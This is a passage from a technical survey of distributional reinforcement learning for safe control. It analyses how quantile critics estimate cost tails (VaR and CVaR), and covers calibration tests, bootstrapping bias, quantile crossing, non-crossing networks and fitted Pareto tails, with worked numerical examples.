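At level 0.95, a calibrated critic should have about 5 exceedances in 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Ten or more would be good evidence that the prediction is too low, since a calibrated critic produces that many only 3% of the time. But if the true exceedance rate is 10%, double the calibrated rate, the count is still below ten in 45% of tests. With 1,000 episodes, the expected count is 50 with a standard deviation of 6.9, and a doubled rate would be obvious.

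Testing at every step as well would add little evidence, because one collision can make the cost return exceed the prediction at hundreds of consecutive steps.

The calibration test needs a modified count when many costs are tied. If 97% of cost returns are 0, the correct 0.95-quantile is 0, but only 3% of outcomes exceed it. The test should therefore check that at most 5% of outcomes lie above the prediction and at least 5% lie at or above it.

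The overall exceedance count can also be correct only because errors cancel between states. A critic whose quantile estimates are too low for crowded layouts and too high for open ones may still have 5% exceedances in total. Grouping episodes by predicted risk or layout and counting exceedances within each group can reveal these errors, although each group contains even fewer tail episodes.

Counting exceedances tests VaR but not CVaR, because cost returns of 101 and 1,000 each count as one exceedance of 100. CVaR can be tested with the mean excess, the average amount by which the exceeding cost returns are above the predicted VaR. For a continuous distribution with the correct VaR, the mean excess should equal CVaR − VaR. This is 1.00 in the exponential example, but a critic that predicts the correct VaR of 3.00 and a CVaR of 3.61 implies 0.61. With five exceedances, the mean excess has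 a standard deviation of 0.45, which is too large to detect the difference of 0.39. The difference reaches two standard errors at about 27 exceedances, or 540 episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming's post-training evaluation could not test their critics' calibration, because it left out the discounting and random actions that the critics' predictions account for.

### Scoring VaR and CVaR together

We use calibration tests to look for errors in a single critic. Ideally, we would compare two critics using a score that is lowest on average for the correct prediction, as the pinball loss is for a quantile, but no such score exists for CVaR alone.

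Two cost distributions show why. At α = 0.1, a cost that is always 50 has a CVaR of 50, and so does a cost that is 100 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. If a score for CVaR existed, predicting 50 would minimize its average under both distributions. Predicting 50 would then also minimize the average score under an equal mixture of the two, because that average is the mean of the two separate averages. But the worst 10% of the mixture consists of 2.5% at 100 and 7.5% at 50, so its CVaR is 62.5.

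Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and CVaR do have scores as a pair. One of them follows from the minimisation formula for CVaR. For a predicted VaR η, a predicted CVaR c > 0 and an observed cost return C, it is

$$S(\eta,c;C)=\frac1c\Big(\eta+\frac{\max(C-\eta,0)}{\alpha}\Big)+\ln c .$$

For any fixed c, the expected score is lowest when η is the true VaR, and the expected value of the bracket is then the true CVaR. This leaves CVaR/c + ln c, which is lowest at c = CVaR. Averaging S over fresh episodes therefore ranks critics by how well they predict VaR and CVaR together. If some states have a CVaR of 0, the logarithm is undefined there, but adding 1 to every cost return and to both predictions fixes this without changing which predictions are correct.

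The shortage of tail data also makes it hard to distinguish critics by their scores. If two critics both predict the correct VaR of 3.00 for the exponential cost, but one predicts a CVaR of 4.00 and the other 3.61, their expected scores differ by only 0.005. Separating them by two standard errors takes about 4,000 episodes, even when both are scored on the same episodes.

### Measurements on trained critics

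The closest published measurements are for critics that predict rewards. Haußmann and Kandemir trained IQN critics off-policy on four simulated robot tasks, froze each policy and ran new episodes. If a critic is calibrated, 80% of the measured returns should fall between its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. The actual shares were 5% on HalfCheetah, 24% on Hopper, 27% on Ant and 46% on Walker2d.

Most of that failure came from bias in the critics' means, which Haußmann and Kandemir attribute to training targets that use the lower of two critics' predictions. After they removed the difference in means, the intervals contained between 85% and 100% of returns, so the predicted distributions were also too wide. On Hopper, the predicted standard deviation was 11 times the measured one. For a cost critic, a mean that is too low would lower the upper quantiles and a spread that is too wide would raise them,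 so two large errors could offset each other and produce an acceptable exceedance count at one level.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) measures coverage in on-policy and off-policy settings, again for rewards. It trains a quantile network with 20 levels and adds a conformal correction, which uses errors on held-out data to adjust the width of the prediction interval. A simple version for costs would shift the predicted 0.95-quantile until only 5% of held-out cost returns exceed it. This corrects the VaR estimate on average over starting states, but does not correct the estimate of the average cost beyond it.

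*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) instead trains for calibration with a loss term that compares each quantile's target level with the share of outcomes below the prediction. It also warns that conformal coverage guarantees may fail in reinforcement learning, because they assume that the calibration data and later data come from similar distributions. In on-policy training, every policy update changes the data distribution, so a correction fitted to one batch is slightly out of date for the next.

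## What does bootstrapping do to the tail?

A critic that trains on complete episodes rounds the cost distribution to N values once, while a critic that bootstraps rounds it at every step, because its targets contain predictions that earlier updates have already rounded. Over a long episode, small rounding errors can add up to a large one, and rare costs are the most easily lost part of the distribution.

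### Why quantiles cannot be passed back exactly

Suppose a critic estimates four quantiles, the highest at level 0.875. From state s, the immediate cost is 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the episode then moves to state A. If the remaining cost at A is always 0, all four quantiles at A are 0, and the top quantile at s is also 0 because only 10% of outcomes from s have any cost. If the remaining cost at A is instead 100 with probability 0.1, the four quantiles at A are still 0, but 19% of outcomes from s now cost at least 100, so the top quantile at s is 100. The quantiles at A are the same in both cases, so no update rule can compute the correct top quantile at s from them in both cases.

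*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* calls a set of statistics Bellman closed if their values at one state can always be computed from the immediate reward, the discount factor and their values at the next states. It proves that no finite set of quantiles is Bellman closed, although the mean is, both alone and together with the variance. Among statistics that are expectations of some function of the return, only moments and sets equivalent to them are Bellman closed.

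This matters for SDAC, whose constraint needs only the first two moments. A critic could in principle learn those moments exactly by bootstrapping, but SDAC computes them from quantile outputs, so errors in the quantiles carry over to the moments.

A quantile critic fills in the missing information by treating its N outputs at the next state as N equally likely outcomes. Taking N new quantiles of the resulting targets is a projection that replaces their distribution with the nearest one made up of N equally likely values.

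### A 50-step chain

If each step of a 50-step episode independently costs 1 with probability 0.01, the undiscounted total cost has a mean of 0.5 and a CVaR of about 2.05 at α = 0.1. A critic with 32 quantile outputs, fitted to complete episodes with the pinball loss, predicts 2 at each of its quantile levels from 0.9 up.

With one-step backups, the same critic gives 0. At the last step, all 32 outputs are correctly 0, because the cost is 0 with probability 0.99 and the highest quantile level is 0.984. The step before it adds its own 1% risk to a next state whose estimated cost is 0, so its outputs are also 0, and the same happens at every earlier step. Each backup loses 0.01 of expected cost, so fifty backups lose the full 0.5. More data would not help. An ordinary expected-cost critic would learn this mean exactly.

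The projection works like rounding. Each output holds 1/32 of the probability. A 1% risk should move 0.32 of an output from 0 to 1, which rounds down to none. A 2% risk should move 0.64 of an output, which rounds up to one, so close to the end of the chain the critic now overestimates:

| Steps left, each with a 2% risk | True CVaR, α = 0.1 | One-step backups | Complete-episode targets |
|---|---|---|---|
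| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.33 |

Further back, the error changes sign. Once seven outputs have reached 1, 25 are still at 0, and 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 of an output should move from 0 to 1. This is exactly on the rounding boundary, and the process stalls. No output ever reaches 2, because only 0.02 × 7 = 0.14 of an output should move from 1 to 2, which rounds to zero. If three of the 50 steps carried the 2% risk and the rest carried none, the estimate at the start would be 1 when the true value is 0.6. The bias can therefore be positive or negative, and a safety margin chosen for one task may be in the wrong direction for another.

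In the chain with a 1% risk, increasing the number of outputs from 64 to 200 improves the CVaR estimate from one-step backups, raising it from 1 to 2.

### How large the error can get

The standard bound uses the Wasserstein distance, which is also the average gap between two quantile functions over all levels. Let E be the largest such error at any state once the updates have settled, and let costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so that cost returns span a range of 1/(1−γ). One projection onto N values adds at most that range divided by 2N. The error carried over from the next state shrinks by γ. Therefore

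$$E\le \frac{1}{2N(1-\gamma)}+\gamma E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E\le\frac{1}{2N(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proved this bound for rewards in problems with finitely many states. *Statistics and Samples* gave an earlier bound with the same dependence on N and γ, but with a constant about six times larger at γ = 0.99. One factor of 1/(1−γ) is the range of returns. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) attributes the other to bootstrapping, because errors accumulate at each stage. It also bounds the resulting error in the mean when rewards have no upper limit, and finds that heavier reward tails can make this error shrink more slowly as N grows.

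For a typical critic the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and N = 32 it is 156, although no cost return can exceed 100. The bound on the CVaR error is even looser, at E/α, because all of the error could lie in the tail. Guaranteeing a CVaR error of at most 1 at α = 0.1 would take 50,000 outputs. These are worst cases, and 200 outputs can be plenty, as the chain shows.

Rowland and colleagues give a tighter version of the bound for problems that become deterministic after k steps, which multiplies it by 1−γ^k. For k = 10, this reduces the bound from 156 to about 15. They suggest that near-deterministic policies in near-deterministic environments may need fewer quantiles. Policies are rarely near-deterministic during on-policy training, because PPO and similar methods explore by sampling random actions at every step.

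None of this guarantees the accuracy of the top output alone. Rowland and colleagues note that the error at the worst level generally does not fall as N grows, so they bound the average error over levels.

Training longer does not remove the error either. Rowland and colleagues proved that when each state has its own table entry instead of sharing a network, sampled one-step updates converge to solutions of the projected equation. When costs are discrete, there can be several solutions. At the stalling point in the chain, for example, one output can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with well-chosen step sizes, the distance to the updates' target at the worst quantile level shrinks roughly as √(N/T) after T updates. In the 1% chain, that target gives a CVaR of 0.

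### Implicit networks and the Huber loss

An IQN has no highest level, so it need not round a 1% risk down to zero. If it represented the jump at level 0.99 exactly, its outputs at uniformly drawn levels would be true samples of the next state's cost return, and the backups would be correct on average. But an approximation error replaces the rounding error. The network encodes the level with 64 cosine terms, and the fastest takes 1/63, or about 0.016, to go from peak to trough, which is wider than the 0.01 of probability where the accident lies. The later layers have to sharpen the jump with few training draws from that region. If they blur it, the blurred version becomes the training target for the preceding state. *Statistics and Samples* left the analysis of IQNs to future work, so the bounds above do not apply to them.

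With the quantile Huber loss at κ = 1, no error at the last step of the chain exceeds 1, so the outputs are expectiles. At a 1% accident risk, the three highest outputs average 0.22, while the true CVaR is 0.10. The accident no longer vanishes, but the critic overestimates both the CVaR and the mean, which is 0.035 across all 32 outputs instead of 0.01.

The next backup then treats the critic's expectiles or Huber quantiles as possible outcomes, which they are not. For expectiles, *Statistics and Samples* found that this mistake makes the learned distribution collapse to a single value after a few steps. It proposes imputation as a remedy. Before each backup, the algorithm solves for a set of outcomes whose expectiles or Huber quantiles match the critic's outputs, then bootstraps from those outcomes.

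The experiment used a 15-state chain with rewards and no cost limit, in which each forward move had a 5% chance of sending the agent back to the start. Imputation greatly reduced the error in the Huber quantiles, but it requires solving an optimisation problem to build the targets, and standard quantile critics omit it.

### Longer targets

A critic can bootstrap less often. An n-step target adds up n observed costs before using a prediction:

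$$c_t+\gamma c_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}c_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n\theta_j(s_{t+n}),\qquad j=1,\dots,N.$$

In the 1% chain with 32 outputs, the CVaR at the start is 0 with one-step targets, 1.33 with five-step targets and 2 with ten-step targets. A ten-step block has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one accident, which corresponds to about three of the 32 outputs, so rounding no longer removes the accidents. A Monte Carlo target is the limiting case, in which the block is the whole episode.

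Monte Carlo targets are noisier than one-step targets. A one-step target uses N predicted outcomes from the next state's distribution, which draw on many earlier episodes, while a Monte Carlo target is one number from one episode. An accident also enters the targets of all the states visited before it in that episode, so a single unlucky episode can raise the upper outputs at hundreds of states.

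TD(λ) avoids choosing a single n by combining all the n-step targets, weighting each by (1−λ)λ^(n−1). At λ = 0 only the one-step target remains, and at λ = 1 the target is the Monte Carlo return. A distributional critic has to mix the targets' probability distributions, because averaging their values would remove randomness and shrink the tail.

Kim and colleagues built such a mixture for SDAC. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of each stored trajectory, and at step t it does the following:

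1. **Shift.** It takes the finished target distribution for step t+1, multiplies every value by γ and adds the observed cost c_t.
2. **Mix.** It combines these values with the one-step target, which comes from the critic's outputs at the next state and a newly sampled action. When the data are on-policy, the shifted values share a total weight of λ and the one-step values share 1−λ.
3. **Sort.** It puts all the values in order and adds up their weights, which gives the cumulative distribution.
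4. **Project.** It reads off a fixed number of evenly spaced quantiles and passes them back to step t−1.

For example, suppose c_t = 0, γ = 1 and each distribution has four values. The shifted target is 0, 0, 10, 20 and the one-step target is 0, 0, 0, 10. At λ = 0.75, each shifted value has weight 0.1875 and each one-step value has weight 0.0625. The cumulative weight is 0.5625 at 0, 0.8125 at 10 and 1 at 20, so the quantiles at levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are 0, 0, 10 and 20. At λ = 0.4, the value 20 has weight 0.1 and the projection drops it, leaving 0, 0, 0 and 10.

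SDAC projects the target distribution at every step, mainly to save memory. It keeps 50 values in the target for a critic with 25 outputs, so that less information is lost in the projection. At its setting of λ = 0.97, the one-step target has a weight of 3%, so the projection keeps only one or two of its values. Most of the critic's own tail is lost, and the observed costs must supply the tail instead. Kim and colleagues prove that the targets lead to the true distribution, but their proof assumes an infinite number of values.

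They measured the effect of λ on a toy problem with two states and normally distributed rewards. The figures are Wasserstein distances between the learned and true return distributions, averaged over the last five iterations:

| λ | After 5 iterations | After 15 iterations | After 25 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.813 | 3.498 | 2.835 |
| 0.5 | 4.621 | 2.925 | 2.057 |
| 0.9 | 4.141 | 1.389 | 0.923 |
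| 1.0 | 2.886 | 1.509 | 1.109 |

Monte Carlo targets were best at first, but λ = 0.9 overtook them by iteration 15 and ended with a much lower standard deviation, 0.019 against 0.476. Kim and colleagues interpret the table as a trade-off between bias and variance. Part of the gap is probably due to slower learning at λ = 0, where the distance was still falling when the experiment stopped. The test also covers the whole distribution of a reward, so it is weak evidence about the top few percent of a cost.

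A second experiment varied λ on a Safety Gym task in which a simulated robot drives to goals among hazards. Larger λ led to fewer constraint violations but also lower reward. Kim and colleagues attribute the fewer violations to lower bias in the constraint estimate and the lower reward to higher variance. A simpler explanation, that a more cautious policy earns less, would also fit the curves.

Kim and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether distributional critics made SDAC safer. In the main text, they explain that OffTRC, SDAC's predecessor, was less safe in most cases because it lacked distributional critics. But in the appendix, they test SDAC's components separately on the same robot task. When they added only distributional critics to OffTRC, its reward was similar to SDAC's, but its cost rate settled above the limit of 0.025. When they changed only the policy update, to use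 predicted returns for state-action pairs instead of advantages, the cost rate fell quickly and the reward was the lowest of the variants. On that evidence, the distributional critics mostly raised reward. All of these runs were off-policy, and none limited CVaR.

### Distributions that collapse toward their mean

Rounding removed the tail in the chain, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a related failure in IQNs in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Repeated backups narrow the learned distribution around its mean. Their example has four states in a row, and the only randomness is in the reward at the last state, which comes from one of two bell curves centred at −2 and 2. Apart from discounting, the distribution at the first state should have the same shape as this reward distribution, but the IQN's was visibly too narrow. They attribute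 the narrowing to accumulated bias in the quantiles, which the Huber loss makes worse.

A categorical critic can err in the opposite direction. In a similar chain in *Statistics and Samples*, it made the distribution too wide because each backup splits probability between neighbouring fixed values.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, RQIQN, adds a correction to the training target that depends on the quantile level. They derive it by asking which quantile estimate does best under the worst distribution within a distance ε of the observed targets. In the simplest case the correction is

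$$\Delta(\tau)=\varepsilon\,(2\tau-1).$$

This raises the 0.95 output by 0.9ε, lowers the 0.05 output by the same amount and leaves the mean unchanged. The size ε starts at 1 and decays during training.

The correction widens every distribution, even when there is no risk. In the 1% chain with 32 fixed outputs and a constant ε, it accumulates over the 50 backups to a CVaR of about 45ε at the start, and it would give the same value if accidents were impossible. It would also push the lower outputs below zero, although cost returns cannot be negative.

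The derived correction grows without limit near quantile levels 0 and 1, so Zhang and colleagues replace it by default with a bounded formula, which is printed with the opposite sign. They describe subtracting this correction on the prediction side to avoid inflating the targets. With the loss as printed, it would lower the critic's raw upper outputs, so anyone using it for a cost critic would need to check which values to read.

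In simulated boat navigation among obstacles and currents, RQIQN reached the goal in 83% of episodes and collided in 16%, compared with 65% and 22% for an IQN. Much of the difference in success came from timeouts, which ended 13% of the IQN's episodes and under 1% of RQIQN's. The spread across the five training runs suggests that a single failed run caused nearly all of the IQN's timeouts. When both methods chose actions by the CVaR of reward near obstacles, their collision rates were 14% and 15%. RQIQN also beat the IQN on most of nine Atari games. On Q*bert, Zhang and colleagues also tried the simple correction above, and it did worse than the default. All the experiments were off-policy, used rewards and had no cost limit, and none checked whether the wider tails matched observed returns.

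### What on-policy training changes

Long targets suit on-policy training. SDAC reweights stored actions by multiplying many probability ratios, and the product can be very noisy. The ratios equal 1 in a fresh batch, which already contains complete episodes, so a Monte Carlo or TD(λ) target needs no extra simulation. Some bootstrapping remains where a batch cuts an episode short. Kim and colleagues mention GMAC, a 2021 method that builds similar mixtures by sampling and works only on-policy.

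Long targets also help the critic adjust faster when the policy changes. Suppose an update makes the last step of the 50-step chain dangerous, and the algorithm computes one-step targets once per batch. Information about the danger then moves back by one state per batch, so the prediction at the start doesn't change until 50 batches later, after 50 more policy changes. With Monte Carlo targets, the target at the start includes the 50th cost in the first batch. With TD(λ), the returns that include the 50th cost make up λ^49 of the target's weight at the start, which is 22% at λ = 0.97 but only 0.6% at λ = 0.9. If the algorithm then projects the target onto 50 values, as SDAC does, a 0.6% share can disappear.

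Even a perfect Monte Carlo critic describes the policy that collected the batch rather than the updated policy, but the cap on each policy update keeps the difference small. A bootstrapped critic can lag much further behind because its targets include older predictions. These overstate the tail while the policy is becoming safer and understate it when pursuing reward makes the policy riskier.

The pinball loss makes the lag uneven. Under plain gradient steps, undoing the effect of one accident on the 0.984 output takes 63 safe outcomes, so the critic may keep predicting a kind of accident for many batches after the policy stops having it.

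## Does quantile crossing distort the CVaR estimate?

Quantile crossing occurs when a critic's output for a higher quantile level is below its output for a lower one, which no real distribution allows. It distorts a CVaR estimate only if the estimate selects the tail outputs by their quantile level and an output inside the tail crosses one outside it.

### Why outputs cross

The pinball loss scores each output separately, so it does not penalize crossing. This does little harm in a table with a separate entry for every state. If the outputs start in order and all train on the same targets, an update can push two of them past each other by less than one step. Once they have crossed, the higher-level output has at most as many targets below it as the other, so every later update shrinks the crossing.

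A neural network lacks this protection, because an update at one state also changes the outputs at other states, by different amounts for different quantile levels. Let x measure how crowded a layout is, and suppose a simple critic's 0.85 output is 2 + 10x and its 0.95 output is 6 + 4x. At x = 0 the outputs are 2 and 6, in the right order, but at x = 1 they are 12 and 10. If few training episodes have x above 0.5, the crossing barely affects the loss.

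Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, distinguish two causes of quantile crossing. One is estimation error from a finite sample, which shrinks with more data. The other is a model too rigid to follow the true quantiles. Such a model's curves can cross no matter how much data it is fitted to. They treat crossing that sampling error can't explain as a sign that the model is wrong, and recommend a more flexible one.

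In an IQN, the random draw of quantile levels can also contribute to crossing, because each transition trains only the levels drawn for it. If the draws for a rare accident include 0.96 but nothing higher, the update raises the output at 0.96 directly and the output at 0.98 only through shared weights. These differences even out over many updates for common outcomes, but they may not when there are only a handful of accidents. Sparse tail data can therefore make crossing more likely at high levels.

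Crossing also depends on the true gaps between quantiles. For the exponential cost used earlier, the top two of 32 quantiles are 1.10 apart, while neighbours near the median are only 0.06 apart, so larger errors at the top don't always produce more crossings. But if the cost has a ceiling that many episodes reach, the upper quantiles are equal, and even a small error can put their estimates in the wrong order.

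### Which calculations depend on the order

The mean of all outputs doesn't depend on their order, and neither do the moments that SDAC uses. The usual set of bootstrapped targets doesn't either, because each output trains on every output at the next state. The critic in *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) is an exception. It trains each output only on the next state's output at the same quantile level, so a crossing at the next state passes directly into the targets.

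Zhou, Wang and Feng (*Non-crossing quantile regression for deep reinforcement learning*, 2020) found severe crossings early in training on the Atari game Breakout, and worse ones with fewer samples. They blame crossing for the agent's difficulty in telling two actions apart, and a version with ordered outputs told them apart sooner. But the agent compared mean returns, which don't depend on the order of the outputs, so that order could not have changed its choice. The crossings were more likely a symptom of inaccurate outputs.

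Their second example is closer to CVaR. It uses an exploration bonus based on how far the outputs above the median level spread from the median, and this bonus does depend on the order of the outputs. In Montezuma's Revenge, crossings inflated the bonus for the worse of two actions. Both examples come from off-policy agents trained on reward.

Quantile crossing can lower a CVaR estimate that selects outputs by index. Suppose a critic has ten outputs, the last three are 14, 12 and 13, and the others are lower. At α = 0.2, the top two by index average 12.5, while the top two after sorting average 13.5. With a limit of 13, the first estimate meets the constraint and the second violates it. If the last three outputs were 12, 14 and 13, both methods would give 13.5, because the crossing would be inside the tail.

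McCarthy and colleagues use the minimisation form of CVaR with a fixed-level critic, and this form doesn't need sorted outputs. It treats the ten outputs as equally likely costs and gives 13.5 in any order. But their bound for several critics combines the critics' outputs index by index before computing CVaR, as does COX-Q in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. A crossing in one critic therefore changes which values the method combines.

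For an IQN, sorting does not change the CVaR estimate if the algorithm samples only levels above 1−α. At α = 0.2, the estimate leaves out a value of 14 at level 0.75 because the algorithm samples only levels above 0.8. For sorting to have an effect, the algorithm has to query evenly spaced levels over the whole range, sort the values and average the largest fraction α.

### What sorting does to the error

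Sorting can never lower the estimate. If the estimate averages k outputs, selecting by index gives the average of one particular set of k, whereas sorting gives the largest average of any such set. The result also holds for fractional weights that do not decrease with level. Whenever θ_i > θ_j but the weights satisfy w_i < w_j, swapping the two values changes the weighted sum by

$$(w_j-w_i)(\theta_i-\theta_j)>0 .$$

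Swapping out-of-order quantile estimates until they are sorted never lowers the CVaR estimate. Sorting therefore makes a cost constraint at least as strict, but that doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that sorting (which they call rearrangement) never increases the error of the whole quantile curve, whether measured as average absolute, root-mean-square or largest error. For example, suppose two true quantiles are 10 and 11 and the critic predicts 14 and 12. Sorting the predictions changes the absolute errors from 4 and 1 to 2 and 3. Their sum is still 5, but the sum of their squares falls from 17 to 13 and the largest error from 4 to 3. The theorem holds however the critic produced its estimates, so it covers neural networks.

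The theorem does not extend to the average of the top few outputs. Keswani and colleagues proved that the CVaR error is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error over all levels. Sorting cannot increase δ, so it cannot raise this bound, but it can still increase the actual CVaR error within the bound.

The worst case is a cost that never varies. Suppose the true cost is 20 in every episode and each of ten outputs equals 20 plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The top two by index average 20 in expectation. After sorting, they average about 21.27, because sorting puts the outputs with the largest positive errors at the top. The root-mean-square error of the CVaR estimate nearly doubles, from 0.71 to 1.36. Sorting leaves the error of the whole curve unchanged. A companion paper, *Improving Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (2007),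 notes that this holds for any constant target. With 32 outputs, the top two after sorting would average about 1.9 too high.

This bias is substantial only when the noise is large relative to the gaps between the true quantiles. If two outputs have independent standard normal noise and the larger is used to estimate the upper quantile, the estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 when the true values are equal, 0.20 when they are 1 apart, and less than 0.01 when they are 3 apart. Outputs of one network often share errors, which shift them all together and cause no sorting bias.

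### Networks that cannot cross

Another approach is to prevent crossing during training. The mildest version is the penalty in *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution*, which discourages crossing but does not rule it out. It adds to the loss whenever the output for one quantile exceeds the output for the next higher quantile. For outputs of 14, 12 and 13, the penalty is 2 times a chosen weight, because 14 exceeds 12 by 2.

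Zhou, Wang and Feng built the order into their network, NC-QR-DQN. It produces N positive shares that add up to 1, takes their running total, multiplies it by a non-negative scale and adds an offset, so each output is at least as high as the one before. On 57 Atari games, this network had higher mean and median scores than the same critic without the restriction. Both agents used the order-dependent exploration bonus, so part of the gain may come from a better bonus instead of better quantiles.

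*Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) showed that adding positive increments between an IQN's sampled levels keeps the values within each sample in order, but values from different samples can still cross. The paper's network, NDQFN, instead places its increments at fixed levels from 0.001 to 0.999 and interpolates linearly between them. Compared with an IQN that had the same other improvements, NDQFN raised the mean score on 55 Atari games from 1,207% to 1,724% of the human baseline, but lowered the median from 224% to 212%.

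The straight lines between the fixed points can distort the tail. With 32 intervals, the last one runs from level 0.969 to 0.999. Even if every fixed point were exactly right for the exponential cost, the average between levels 0.95 and 0.999 would be 4.45 instead of the true 3.92, because the true curve bends upwards, below the line.

In *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) predict the mean of the quantiles and the gaps between them separately. For a mean of 10 and gaps of 2, 3 and 7, the four outputs are 5.25, 7.25, 10.25 and 17.25. The activation function makes every gap strictly positive. They prefer this to an activation that allows zero gaps, which can merge quantiles that should differ. But zero gaps are often correct for costs, since many quantiles are exactly 0 when most episodes incur no cost. In their Atari experiment,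 they switched to an activation that allows zero gaps because most gaps there were close to zero. That version, also trained off-policy, beat NC-QR-DQN on most of six games.

They also measured quantile error directly, on simulated regression problems where the true quantiles are known. The table gives the average absolute error at level 0.95 with 512 training samples, over 100 repetitions:

| Network | Guaranteed order | Linear problem | Wave-shaped problem |
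|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs, no restriction | No | 0.346 | 0.301 |
| Lowest quantile plus positive gaps | Yes | 0.298 | 0.256 |
| NC-QR-DQN | Yes | 0.529 | 0.799 |
| Mean plus positive gaps (Shen and colleagues) | Yes | 0.296 | 0.228 |

Two ordered networks beat the unrestricted one, but NC-QR-DQN did much worse, even though its outputs never cross. The design of the network mattered more than the guarantee against crossing. These problems involved no bootstrapping. The highest quantile level tested was 0.95, so the results provide little evidence about the average cost beyond it.

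An ordered prediction can also be badly calibrated. In the earlier 50-step chain with a 1% risk per step, one-step backups gave 32 outputs of 0, which are in order but miss the risk. Zhou, Wang and Feng state a theorem that repeated updates of their ordered critic converge to the true quantiles at its chosen levels. The chain is a counterexample, because the updates settle at 0 while the true upper quantiles are 2.

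None of these experiments compared a predicted CVaR with the true one. *Monotonic Quantile Network for Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Bai, Xiao and colleagues, is closer in purpose, since it uses a non-crossing network and chooses a policy by the CVaR of its predicted return. However, it learns off-policy from a fixed dataset, and it maximises the CVaR of reward instead of limiting cost.

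The on-policy example is RAC, a PPO-based method from Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*. Its policy takes as input how high the cost so far is compared with the usual cost by that point, expressed as a quantile level. To convert a cost into a level, RAC needs a critic whose quantile curve never turns back. One of its two designs is

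$$f(s,a,\tau)=w_1 N_1(s,a)\cos(\pi\tau)+w_2N_2(s,a),$$

where N₁ and N₂ are network outputs and the weights w₁ and w₂ lie between 0 and 1. The cosine falls steadily from 1 to −1 as τ goes from 0 to 1, so the formula can be inverted. But the curve rises with τ only if N₁ is negative, which the formula does not guarantee. Training has to find the right sign. The curve is also symmetric about its midpoint, so it cannot represent a cost that is usually 0 and occasionally 100.

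This invertible critic describes past cost, while RAC predicts future cost with an ordinary IQN, whose quantiles can still cross. Yang, Jin and colleagues compared RAC with the off-policy WCSAC on two robot navigation tasks, with a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1. Over 100 test episodes per task, the average cost of the worst 10% was 20.0 for RAC and 25.0 for WCSAC with the simpler robot, and 13.0 for RAC and 46.2 for WCSAC with the car. RAC also earned less reward, −3.7 against 4.1 with the simpler robot and −28.8 against 5.1 with the car. These figures measure the trained policies, not the accuracy of either critic's CVaR estimates. The two methods also differ in their policy inputs, training data and constraints, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the invertible critic.

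## Can fitted tails, truncation or ensembles correct the estimate?

Sorting the quantiles does not fix the larger errors. A critic still has few outputs near the top of the distribution and few samples to fit them, and its training targets can still omit rare costs. Longer targets help retain those costs. Three other methods adjust the estimate itself: fitting a smooth curve to the tail, deleting some of the quantiles, and comparing several critics.

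### Fitting a curve to the tail

A fitted tail addresses the shortage of levels and samples at the top. It uses the moderately bad outcomes, which are more common, to infer how bad the rarest ones are. The justification is the peaks-over-threshold theorem. Take a high threshold u and look only at the excess C − u in cases where the cost C is above it. For a wide class of distributions, as u rises towards the highest possible cost, the excess approaches a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD):

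$$P(C-u\le x\mid C>u)\approx 1-\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. If ξ > 0, the tail falls like a power of the cost. If ξ = 0, the formula becomes the exponential distribution, and if ξ < 0, the tail stops at u − σ/ξ. The class covers the normal, exponential and uniform distributions, but not a cost that is always either 0 or 100.

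Let p be the share of outcomes above u. For any tail fraction α smaller than p,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\Big[\Big(\frac p\alpha\Big)^{\xi}-1\Big],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+\frac{\sigma+\xi(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-u)}{1-\xi}\quad(\xi<1).$$

The CVaR formula works because the excess over VaR also follows a GPD, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(VaR_α − u), and a GPD's mean is its scale divided by 1 − ξ. At ξ ≥ 1 that mean is infinite. Real episodes have a limited length and usually a limited cost per step, so their CVaR is finite and a fitted ξ of 1 or more means the fit has failed. The estimate is also unreliable when ξ is just below 1, because dividing by 1 − ξ magnifies errors in the scale, by a factor of ten at ξ = 0.9.

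Take the exponential cost with mean 1 and a critic with 32 exact outputs. Its highest level is 0.984, so at α = 0.01 the best it could do without a fitted tail was 4.16, against a true CVaR of 5.61. The outputs at levels 0.859, 0.953 and 0.984 are 1.96, 3.06 and 4.16. The share of outcomes above each is a third of the share above the one before, so the shape follows from the two gaps:

$$\xi=\frac{\ln\big[(4.16-3.06)/(3.06-1.96)\big]}{\ln 3}=0 .$$

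With u = 1.96, p = 0.141 and σ = 1, the formulas give a VaR of 4.61 and a CVaR of 5.61, both correct. This is the ideal case, since an exponential tail is exactly a GPD. Now move the top output by 0.8, about one standard deviation when 100 samples determine it:

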